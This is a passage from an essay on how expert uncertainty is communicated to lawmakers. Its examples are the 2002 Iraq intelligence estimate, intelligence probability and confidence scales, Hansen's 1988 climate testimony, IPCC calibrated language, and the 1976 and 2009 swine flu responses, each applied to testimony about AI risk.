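- The Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but thought that the tubes were probably not part of it.
- The Air Force's intelligence director did not agree that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Their small size suggested reconnaissance.

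On page 84, in an annex, the State Department's bureau also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

At the same time, the agencies published an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The Senate committee later compared the two texts.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
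| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Department of Energy named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | Air Force dissent in full | "Most analysts" think them probably meant for biological agents; no dissent given |
| Delivery of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

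The official in charge told the committee that the "we" phrases were removed for style, because nobody yet knew whose name would be on the paper. Officials left out the names of dissenting agencies because they feared Iraq would learn which cover stories Americans found believable. Neither explanation involves an intention to deceive, and the committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations. Still, the public document expressed more certainty than the one the agencies had written for themselves.

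The phrase "most intelligence specialists" was accurate as a count but misleading. The four agencies that had analysed all the available evidence on the tubes were split two against two. The CIA's side had a majority only because two other agencies, which collect intelligence but do not analyse evidence of every kind, agreed with it. The dissenters on the tubes and on the drones included the agencies that the committee described as widely regarded as the main experts. A witness who tells a committee what "most AI researchers" think should therefore also say what the people who study the danger in question think.

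Few members of Congress saw the fuller version. They had to read it in a secure room in the Capitol, as PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* explains, and many relied on briefings instead. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* found 22 senators who said they had read all 92 pages before the vote, while the offices of 38 said their senators had not. Even 22 may be too high, since the Washington Post had reported in 2004 that no more than six senators were recorded as reading past the five-page summary. On 11 October the Senate authorised the use of force by 77 votes to 23. The House vote was 296 to 133, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*. We can't know how many of those votes the missing caveats would have changed.

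After the invasion, searchers found no such stockpiles. The Senate committee tried to judge the analysts only on what they had known in 2002, since skilled analysis can still turn out wrong. It concluded that most of the major judgements overstated the evidence or lacked support in it, and that the agencies had presented their beliefs as facts. Some of their admissions of uncertainty made the threat sound larger. For example, the statement that "we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts implied that weapons were hidden, although the lack of evidence was also consistent with there being none.

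A British inquiry under Lord Butler reached similar conclusions about the dossier that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002. The inquiry criticised the intelligence service for relying too heavily on human sources it had not properly checked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Disarmament Diplomacy recounts that Butler called it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the analysts' warnings clear enough. The dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. PBS (2004) reported that readers could nonetheless have taken the evidence to be "fuller and firmer" than it was, and that Butler thought Blair may have strengthened that impression by calling the dossier "extensive, detailed and authoritative" in the House of Commons.

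A fixed scale would have caught some of this. "Has" is not on any list of probability words, and an analyst who had to replace it with "very likely" would have had to admit doubt. But analysts can easily avoid a scale by stating a judgement without a probability word. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied the key judgements of American estimates since the 1950s and found that the most common word was "will", used over 700 times.

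A scale would not have corrected the analysts' own error either. The classified text listed "Iraq possesses proscribed chemical and biological weapons" under "high confidence". It listed whether Saddam Hussein would attack the American homeland, or share such weapons with al-Qaeda, under "low confidence". Officials left the discussion of when Iraq would use its weapons out of the public paper, partly because their confidence was low. The public therefore read about a potential attack on the homeland without learning how little the agencies knew about it.

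Caveats are easily lost when they are separate from the claims they qualify. When officials once insisted on tables of figures that nobody could really estimate, Kent's office overprinted the tables in red with an instruction never to use them without the accompanying warnings. An AI company summarising a long safety submission for a hearing could help keep its main caveat from being lost by putting it in the same sentence as the finding.

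### How accurate the forecasts are

The Iraq estimate was a single failure, which is weak evidence of how well analysts usually judge likelihood. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. They could do this because the forecasts had numerical probabilities attached. The analysts were very well calibrated and very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that they expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

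Underconfidence is safer for an analyst's reputation than overconfidence, but it can stop a government from acting when it should. If events that an agency calls 75% likely happen 90% of the time, a government that acts only above 80% will repeatedly fail to act on them. The Canadian result is good evidence that trained people can forecast political events well and express their forecasts on a common scale. It doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, for which no comparable forecasting record exists.

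### Words or numbers

The British government prefers words to the numerical ranges they stand for, on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and "55%" would therefore look more precise than it is. American analysts made the same objection in the 1970s, when the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, tried percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the trial, which came after a general who later ran the agency had wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

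From January 1976 the agency printed a percentage beside judgements in some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their opinions. Of the 128 who replied, a majority liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. With only 17% replying, most of the respondents may have been enthusiasts, and a separate study based on 97 interviews in 1977 found that numerical scales had not proved very popular. The practice faded after its supporters left office. One analyst who had worked on the reports thought that the percentages were undermined by poor training and by the agency's failure to track whether its judgements came true.

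*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for using numbers instead of probability words. The researchers rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad bands like those that analysts' words represent. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the bands matched the words American analysts now use, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

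Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 79% chance. On the American scale that becomes "likely", and a reader who assumes the middle of the band will take it to mean 67.5%. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty rises from 0.166 to 0.179, or about 8%. Rounding worsened the tournament forecasters' scores, so their finer distinctions contained real information. Their scores would not have worsened if a forecast of "79%" had been no more informative than "somewhere above half".

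This answers the claim that numbers on political questions are always falsely precise, but it leaves open whether the difference between a 3% and a 4% chance of extinction from AI is meaningful. A witness can avoid false precision in such estimates by giving a numerical range such as "between 1% and 30%", which is no more exact than a probability word but doesn't have to be looked up.

Stating probabilities as numbers also makes disagreement visible. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, advisers gave President Obama probabilities from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was there. The members of the Yugoslavia board had disagreed over a wider range in 1951, but nobody noticed because they had all signed the same phrase. Obama treated the odds as fifty-fifty and afterwards complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". His complaint was partly justified, since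 a list of percentages does not explain why advisers differ. An explanation of which evidence each adviser trusted would have helped more than another estimate. Researchers have since run experiments on security officials to test whether numbers also make them overconfident.

The National Research Council, advising American intelligence in 2011, gave another argument for numbers when it warned that analysts who avoid explicit figures cannot check their accuracy over time. A fixed scale partly solves this problem, since an agency can count how often the events it calls "likely" happen.

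### What "low confidence" sounds like

The scales above cover only likelihood. American and British analysts report confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, and climate scientists later began to do much the same. In American estimates, "low confidence" generally means that the information is questionable, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support solid conclusions. It does not indicate whether a claim is likely to be true, whereas in everyday English someone with low confidence in a claim doubts it.

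In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that Covid-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. The agency meant that a research origin was more likely than not, but that the evidence for it was thin. Anyone who took "low confidence" to mean "probably wrong" understood the opposite of the CIA's judgement. The CIA also put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which Directive 203 prohibits in analytic reports because it confuses readers.

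In June a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency indicated that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. President Trump had declared the main sites destroyed, and officials cited the assessment's "low confidence" label as a reason to dismiss it. The label meant that the agency might soon revise its finding, since analysts had had only days to examine the damage, but it was not evidence that the sites had been destroyed.

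Specialists have trouble with confidence labels too. In a 2019 research paper, the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reported that agencies defined the levels differently, that "moderate" seemed to have become the default, and that senior readers were confused. The university also pointed out that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. It makes no sense to say "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then "we have low confidence in this judgment", because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The same reasoning applies to very low probabilities. A company that calls the chance of catastrophe "remote" after two weeks of testing has claimed more than its evidence can support, unless it has other grounds for that judgment.

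The British practice of adding a short explanation to each rating deals with most of this. Analysts state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. An AI developer could tell a regulator: "We think it unlikely, roughly 25% to 35%, that this model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. We tested it for two weeks with 20 people, none of them trained biologists, and a longer trial could raise or lower that figure substantially." The regulator could understand this without knowing what an agency means by "low confidence".

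## Likelihood and confidence stated separately in climate assessments

On 23 June 1988 the physicist James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. The testimony made the front page of the New York Times, and his figure of "99 percent" became famous. He had applied it to only one of several claims, but many listeners applied it to the others as well. Climate scientists later adopted separate scales for likelihood and confidence, which make this kind of mistake harder.

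### What "99 percent" referred to

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, expressed a different degree of certainty about each point.

| Claim | How sure Hansen was |
|---|---|
| The Earth is warmer in 1988 than at any time since measurements began | Stated as fact |
| The recent warming is a real trend and not a chance fluctuation | 99% |
| The greenhouse effect is causing it | "A high degree of confidence"; later, "in my opinion" |
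| By the 1990s, 55% to 70% of Washington's summers will be as hot as the hottest third used to be | An estimate from a climate model |
| The greenhouse effect caused a specific drought | Nobody can say so |

The 99% came from comparing recent warming with the usual variation in global temperature. Hansen (2021) explains in *1988*, a draft memoir chapter, that the global temperature in a given year typically differs from its 30-year average by about 0.13°C. The recent warming was 0.4°C, about three times as much, and Hansen put the probability of such a large change by chance at about 1%.

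Hansen's 1% is the probability of seeing so much warming if only chance were at work, which differs from the probability that chance was at work, given the warming. Suppose a scientist starts out thinking that chance and greenhouse gases are equally likely explanations, and that greenhouse gases would produce this much warming half the time. After seeing the warming, the scientist should put the probability of chance at about 2%. A sceptic who began by giving greenhouse gases only one chance in a hundred should still put it at about 66%. Both accept Hansen's 1% but disagree about the other evidence on the cause, such as the physics of the gases and the behaviour of the sun. Hansen had expressed his judgement of that evidence only in words.

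The Associated Press told its readers that Hansen saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame the warming on man-made gases. Specialists merged the two claims as well. In *Global Warming*, his May 1989 testimony to a House subcommittee, the climatologist Stephen Schneider tried to correct misunderstandings of Hansen but also applied the 99% to the cause. So did Gavin Schmidt (2018), who took over Hansen's old job, in *30 years after Hansen's testimony*. If specialists can lose track of which claim a number belongs to, a senator listening for fifteen minutes probably will too.

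Much of the United States was in drought that summer and, according to most news stories, Hansen blamed it on the greenhouse effect. When other scientists calculated that unusual temperatures in the Pacific Ocean might have caused the drought, headlines announced that the greenhouse effect was not responsible. Schneider called this an artificial debate, because Schneider knew of no qualified scientist who had claimed that the greenhouse effect caused the drought.

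### What colleagues objected to

Even some colleagues who quoted Hansen's testimony correctly thought he had gone too far. On the morning of the hearing, Hansen attended a NASA meeting where the agency's chief earth scientist, Ichtiaque Rasool, said that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming already. Schneider thought warming of several degrees within 50 years was more likely than not, but he wanted another decade or two of data before declaring that the signal had clearly appeared. Hansen's own journal article, published that August, was also more cautious than his testimony. According to ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*, the journal article warned that nobody could yet be certain that the greenhouse effect had produced the warm 1980s.

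Part of this dispute was about which mistake is worse. Scientists lose standing among colleagues if they announce a discovery too early, so they usually demand very strong evidence before saying that they have detected something. A legislature also has to consider the harm of hearing too late. Hansen had planned to address this by telling the senators that "it is time to stop waffling so much", but he forgot and said it to a reporter afterwards. Both standards are defensible, but a witness should tell the committee which one is in use, because legislators can easily mistake "not yet detected" for "probably not happening".

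Hansen made one mistake in his testimony and chose not to correct it in public. He said that slow warming of the Atlantic might bring heat and drought to the Midwest and Southeast, but the institute's model was too crude to support this. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious. A colleague offered to read a clarification at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, but Hansen refused, partly because news of even a minor flaw might cast doubt on the rest of his testimony. Refusing protected the credibility of his main message, but it was less honest than correcting the error. It was also risky, since critics who find an uncorrected error can use it against everything else the witness said.

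Hansen's main claim was right in retrospect, though Schmidt writes that he was going out on "a little bit of a limb". Schmidt compared observed temperatures with simulations that included only natural influences. Even after he doubled the estimate of natural variability, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations warmer than natural influences alone would explain. The threshold for 99% confidence is about 2.6. Because this check uses later models and better data, it doesn't settle whether 99% was the right figure for the evidence available in 1988.

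### The caveats of 1989

Hansen testified again in May 1989, before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Al Gore. This time the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed his written statement and demanded three changes. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024) quotes them in full. The first was a new first-person paragraph describing the projected changes in drought, storms and temperature as "estimates from evolving computer models" and not "reliable predictions". The second was a statement that the relative contributions of nature and human activity to the growth of greenhouse gases remained unknown. The third changed a claim that many policies to reduce carbon dioxide would make economic sense anyway to a claim that any such policy should.

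The first change contradicted the rest of the statement, in which Hansen had deliberately separated the conclusions the models could support from those they could not. The models could not forecast the climate of Des Moines, and their results for it changed with each adjustment. But they all produced more intense drought across most low and middle latitudes, for physical reasons that did not depend on the models' details. The budget office applied a caveat that was true of local forecasts to all of the models' results.

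The second change is a harder case. At the hearing (Hansen 1989, in *Climate Surprises*), Hansen told Gore that the sentence was scientifically correct, at least after the office agreed to exempt chlorofluorocarbons, which have no natural source. He still would not have included it, because scientists were already fairly sure that human activity was driving up carbon dioxide and methane. Scientists can know that the human share is large without knowing the exact shares, but a reader who sees only "scientifically unknown" will not guess that.

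Hansen had warned Gore's office about the edits beforehand, and the story reached the press before the hearing began. A White House spokesman said he had no knowledge of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gore Charges Censorship by White House*. When Gore asked at the hearing why the statement contradicted itself, Hansen said the budget office had written the paragraph. Gore accused the administration of being "scared of the truth", and Hansen interrupted to say that one had to distinguish truth from opinion. Another witness, Jerry Mahlman, had put the odds of more extensive droughts in the middle of continents at two in three. Hansen thought the odds were much higher, but told Gore this was a personal judgement, based partly on unpublished work.

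The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* said that Hansen had been ready to give computer projections more certainty than the science warranted, but it objected to the budget office's edits because they put words in a scientist's mouth. The office could have sent its own witness to say that the models were unreliable. Senators could have questioned that witness, but they could not question whoever wrote an anonymous paragraph.

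The president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, did testify in person, and showed another way true uncertainty can mislead. Gore asked whether doubling carbon dioxide was likely to warm the planet. Bromley cited a British model whose predicted warming fell from 5.2°C to 1.9°C when its author changed how it treated clouds, and concluded, "I simply don't know". The results were genuine, but since both predicted warming, they were only a reason to be unsure how much the planet would warm, which Gore hadn't asked. An AI witness can make the same error by citing uncertainty about a danger's size when asked whether the danger exists.

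### How the projections scored

Hansen's 1988 testimony included projections for three scenarios, because nobody could know how fast greenhouse gases would accumulate. Scenario A assumed that emissions would keep growing as they had, B that growth would slow, and C that drastic cuts would stop the build-up by 2000. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 study by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared these projections and 14 others published since 1970 with measurements up to 2017.

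Their skill score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection no better than assuming no change. One version of the score compares projected with measured warming, and the other compares warming per unit of extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. The second version therefore doesn't penalise a climate model for wrong assumptions about future emissions. The trends in the table are Schmidt's.

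| | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Skill, warming alone | Skill, warming per unit of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Measured | 0.19–0.21°C | | |

Scenario B, which Hansen's article called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming after 1988 by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, whose use fell after an international treaty to protect the ozone layer. With those assumptions corrected, the projection is consistent with observations. Scenario C came closest on warming alone, but it did so by combining far too little heating with too strong a response to it. Of all 17 projections, 10 were consistent with the measured warming, and 14 were once the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and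 actual heating.

Schmidt, Hansen's successor, co-wrote this study with three others, so he was helping to evaluate his predecessor's work. This is less worrying than it sounds because the researchers used five separate temperature records, published their code, and reported an unflattering headline figure for Scenario B.

The scenarios also made Hansen's predictions easier to attack. Schmidt recounts that the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the predictions had been wrong by 300%, using a graph from which someone had erased scenarios B and C. Hansen had made this easier in his spoken statement by calling A "business as usual" and B only "intermediate", without saying that B was the most plausible, as the article had. A witness who presents several AI scenarios should say which one is the best guess, and should separate the forecast of what governments and companies will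 do from the forecast of what the technology will do, so that people can later tell which was wrong.

### Evidence, agreement, confidence, likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, now has rules for the distinctions that were lost in 1988. In the 2007 assessment, each of its working groups used its own method. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common one. It also adopted recommendations from the InterAcademy Council's independent review of the panel that year. A team of authors applies the method to each main finding.

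1. The authors consider writing down their own estimates before they discuss them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.
2. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way count as robust.
3. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
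4. If the evidence and agreement are good enough, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If both are poor, they stop and report only the ratings, for example "limited evidence, low agreement".
5. If they can also support a probability, they add a likelihood term or, preferably, a numerical range. Confidence should then be high or very high.
6. They write a "traceable account" of how they reached the judgement, so that readers can check it.

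The note says that confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or 90%. Likelihood has its own scale, shown here with three extra terms that the note allows where appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
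| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so a climate scientist who calls something likely has ruled out a probability of 50% but not one of 98%. An American intelligence analyst who says "likely" means 55% to 80%. A legislator who hears from both can't tell that they mean different things unless they also give the numbers.

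The scale separates low probabilities better than the intelligence scales do. The Persuasion Tournament's two medians for extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, would be "extremely unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", so the disagreement would at least be visible. Both terms still sound reassuring, and Mastrandrea and colleagues recognised that wording can slant a finding. They recommend stating a probability in both directions, such as a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, and cite evidence that readers interpret the terms differently depending on how serious the outcome would be.

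Authors are warned not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, but a 50% probability is a definite claim, and an alarming one if the event would kill millions.

### One finding, step by step

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Bromley said this quantity made the question unanswerable. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range was 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper.

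To reach this estimate, the authors first had to judge several independent lines of evidence. In the memoir, written decades later, Hansen criticises Bromley for relying on models alone, since a model's result changes with its treatment of clouds, while records of ancient climates show how the real planet responded. Agreement among different kinds of evidence justifies high confidence here, even though each kind has weaknesses. The authors could then attach probabilities to ranges. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4°C, and up to a 34% chance that it does not. "Very likely" means up to a 10% chance that it lies outside the wider range.

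The two confidence levels on the wider range show policymakers that scientists have strong grounds for ruling out a sensitivity below 2°C but weaker grounds for ruling out one above 5°C. If the estimate turns out to be badly wrong, the true sensitivity is more likely to be above the range, the more dangerous direction, than below it. Without the confidence levels, policymakers could assume that both ends of the range are equally certain.

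The finding is also an exception to the 2010 rules, which call for high confidence behind a probability. Stating the exception openly is better than hiding it, which the panel nearly did. The diagram that explains the panel's uncertainty method uses the sensitivity finding as an example, and its first wording gave the ranges without confidence levels. A list of corrections added them. American intelligence analysts could not have written the corrected version, because Directive 203 forbids them to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Combining them makes the climate version harder to read but keeps the caveat next to the number it qualifies.

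Most claims about catastrophic AI risk would not qualify for a stated likelihood under the guidance. For extinction from AI by 2100, the evidence is mainly expert judgement and contested analogies, with no tested theory behind it, and the groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. A team following the guidance would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain the disagreement, without giving a confidence level or a likelihood. Averaging a thousand survey answers would not change that, because more opinions based on the same thin evidence do not make the evidence robust. Narrower claims could qualify. If three independent teams found that a filter blocks about 99% of known kinds of dangerous request, the developer could report that figure with high confidence and state separately that the evidence about unknown kinds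 is limited.

Under this discipline, a legislator told only "limited evidence, low agreement" learns that the experts don't know, but not whether they are debating a chance of one in five or one in a billion. Giving the range of estimates next to the rating, labelled as opinion, would fix that without overstating what anyone knows. The ratings also need to be explained in plain language, because few legislators will have read the definitions. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel, describes the panel's calibrated language as highly specialised.

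### Outcomes that cannot be ruled out

A "likely" range leaves out up to a third of the probability, and the worst outcomes are usually in the part left out. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore asked assessment authors to describe the extremes as well, with numbers where possible and in words otherwise. They reasoned that risk depends on both probability and consequences, so an improbable outcome can matter more to a decision than the probable ones.

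Sea level is the clearest example. Scientists understand fairly well how much water expands as it warms, but much less well how quickly the ice sheets could break up. A range based only on the processes they can model may therefore stop well short of the worst that could happen. RealClimate (2021), a site run by climate scientists, noted that the panel's 2021 report again raised its projections for 2100 and added a high-end case. The report stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes".

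The panel calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The term is slightly misleading, because the panel's definition includes outcomes whose probability is not well known and might not be low. A planner who reads only the label could be reassured that an outcome is unlikely when its probability is unknown.

The sea-level sentence gives no probability, because no defensible one was available, but it does give a size, two dates and the emissions on which they depend, and it names the process that scientists do not understand. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last until 2150 can use it to check whether the barrier could be raised later. Keeping this case outside the likely range also prevents fears about the ice from inflating the central estimate.

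The phrase "cannot be ruled out" has the same weakness as "possible", which Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to use in much the same way. Very little can be ruled out completely, so the phrase could introduce any imaginable disaster. Its use for the ice sheets is justified because the panel named physical processes that could plausibly produce the result. A sceptical senator could ask a glaciologist what measurements would settle the question, but "We cannot rule out that AI will destroy humanity" gives the senator nothing specific to ask about. An AI witness could meet the higher standard by saying something like, "If companies let AI systems run most of their own safety research by 2030, we cannot rule out that a flaw in those systems would go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. We can't give a probability, because we have no reliable way to detect such a flaw. A test that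 caught deliberately planted flaws would change our view."

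## Worst-case scenarios and conditional projections in pandemics

Public health officials facing a new virus may have a week to work out how to describe outcomes that nobody can rule out, whereas climate scientists had decades. Officials often use a reasonable worst case or a conditional projection.

A reasonable worst case is a planning scenario that is severe but plausible. A town can build its flood wall for a river three metres above normal without predicting that the river will rise that far. A conditional projection describes what would follow if some condition held, usually that nobody acts. A doctor who tells a smoker "at this rate you'll be dead by 60" hopes the smoker will quit and live longer. Some witnesses' estimates of AI catastrophe "on the current path" are conditional projections.

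Listeners tend to hear both worst-case scenarios and conditional projections as forecasts. Headlines usually include the number but leave out its purpose or condition, and the "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" sounds a lot like "likely". People later compare the number with the actual toll, which is a fair way to test a forecast but not a scenario meant for planning.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

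In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill. One died after refusing a hospital bed and going on an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in this recruit and three others. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but investigators found no human-to-human spread outside the base.

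Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), used files and interviews to reconstruct what the government did next. The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March and agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but did not argue about these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement and not scientific fact. The chapters *Cooper Endorses* and *Ford Announces* describe how the warning reached the President.

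| Date | Who gave the warning | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The CDC's advisers | A pandemic is possible |
| 13 March | David Sencer, the CDC's director, in a memo meant for the White House | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | "There will be a major flu epidemic", and it "will kill one million Americans" |
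| 22 March | Health officials, to President Ford | Possible, with the probability "unknown" |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic |
| April | Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, to Congress | "A strong possibility" and "a good likelihood" |

Mathews presented a possible pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Edwin Kilbourne, the specialist who was surest that a pandemic was coming, expected a fairly mild one. A million deaths would have required the flu to both spread widely and be very severe. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500. At 20% each, it was 1 in 25. The advisers recalled their odds after the pandemic had not occurred, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

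When Mathews asked for the probability, Cooper's deputy said it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean at least "greater than zero," which was enough for him to support the largest vaccination campaign the country had ever tried. He decided that the government had to act, because no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the risk had seemed too small to bother with.

An honest estimate of the odds might still have supported making a vaccine. Using Mathews's figure of a million deaths, a 1 in 2,500 chance of a pandemic means 400 expected deaths, and a 1 in 25 chance means 40,000. The vaccine later proved to have a rare side effect, which Neustadt and Fineberg estimated killed about one in every two million people vaccinated, or roughly 100 people if the whole country had taken it. Nobody knew that figure in March, but the low odds of a pandemic were already a reason to make the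 vaccine and store it until a second outbreak, since probably nobody would need it.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, raised this on 10 March. According to a New York Times reporter in the room, Alexander asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had already discussed stockpiling with CDC staff, who dismissed the idea because flu could cross a city before a vaccine took effect. In his memo, Sencer then presented manufacture and mass vaccination as a single decision due within two weeks, though only manufacture was that urgent.

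President Ford tried to find out whether experts disagreed. On 24 March he met with a group of scientists, but Alexander was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts. One of the scientists later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait for proof of a real threat.

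By the summer there was still no sign of a pandemic, but Cooper could still truthfully tell Ford that one was possible and that its probability was unknown. That would have remained true however long the virus failed to spread, so it gave Ford no reason to stop the vaccination programme. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among the vaccinated. Only one person had caught swine flu that autumn without a direct link to pigs.

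Many journalists, doctors and politicians remembered the programme as a fiasco. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press considered above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". The effect on the wider public seemed small. But the CDC would need the people who had lost faith in it to pass on its next warning, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected them to suspect it of raising another false alarm.

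The book's main remedy is to ask experts Alexander's question before the decision: what evidence, about what and by when, would make them change course, and what would they do instead? A legislature could ask the same of a witness who wants an emergency limit on AI training. Asking what the witness would do instead matters because a witness may agree that new evidence would lower the risk without saying which rule should then lapse.

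### The 65,000 deaths of 2009

*Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg about these lessons, appeared in June, when a different swine flu was spreading around the world. On 16 July, when fewer than 60 people had died in the United Kingdom, the government issued a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. It cut the figure to 19,000 on 3 September and to 1,000 on 22 October. By the following March, 457 people were known to have died.

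*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) reviewed the response for the government. England's chief medical officer had taken great care to tell reporters that the numbers were for planning and not predictions. Some reported them that way, but the impression still spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. Hine concluded that officials should reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case" because it suggests a fairly likely outcome, when the outcome is usually unlikely.

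Some of the people Hine interviewed also objected to choosing the most pessimistic value for every input. Suppose planners choose an infection rate that has a 1 in 10 chance of being reached or exceeded, and a death rate that is equally unlikely. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100. With four such inputs it is 1 in 10,000, and few people would call a scenario that unlikely reasonable.

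Modellers also lacked a good estimate of how many people had caught the virus. Ten deaths among 1,000 known patients suggest a death rate of 1%, but if another 99,000 people had it so mildly that they never saw a doctor, the true rate is 0.01%. Ministers pressed for forecasts anyway, and Hine reminded them that modellers are not "court astrologers".

The figure of 65,000 deaths was useful for planning. In May some regions were struggling to plan for even 55,000, but by August all of them had plans for 65,000. Once the first wave had provided enough data, the modellers forecast the second wave very accurately, but the government never used those forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on planning assumptions. Hine recommended publishing forecasts at regular intervals, so that no single figure would be big news and readers would get used to seeing the forecasts change.

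Hine judged the overall response "proportionate and effective". It cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010) in Public Finance, and StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* describes sharp criticism of the government for overreacting. Both views can be defended. Much of the money went on vaccines and drugs that would have been worth the price in a severe pandemic, but critics could easily use the worst-case figure of 65,000 deaths to make the spending look foolish.

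### One scenario for every pandemic

British planners kept using the reasonable worst case for the next decade. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2024 *Module 1 report* lists the death tolls they assumed.

| National risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

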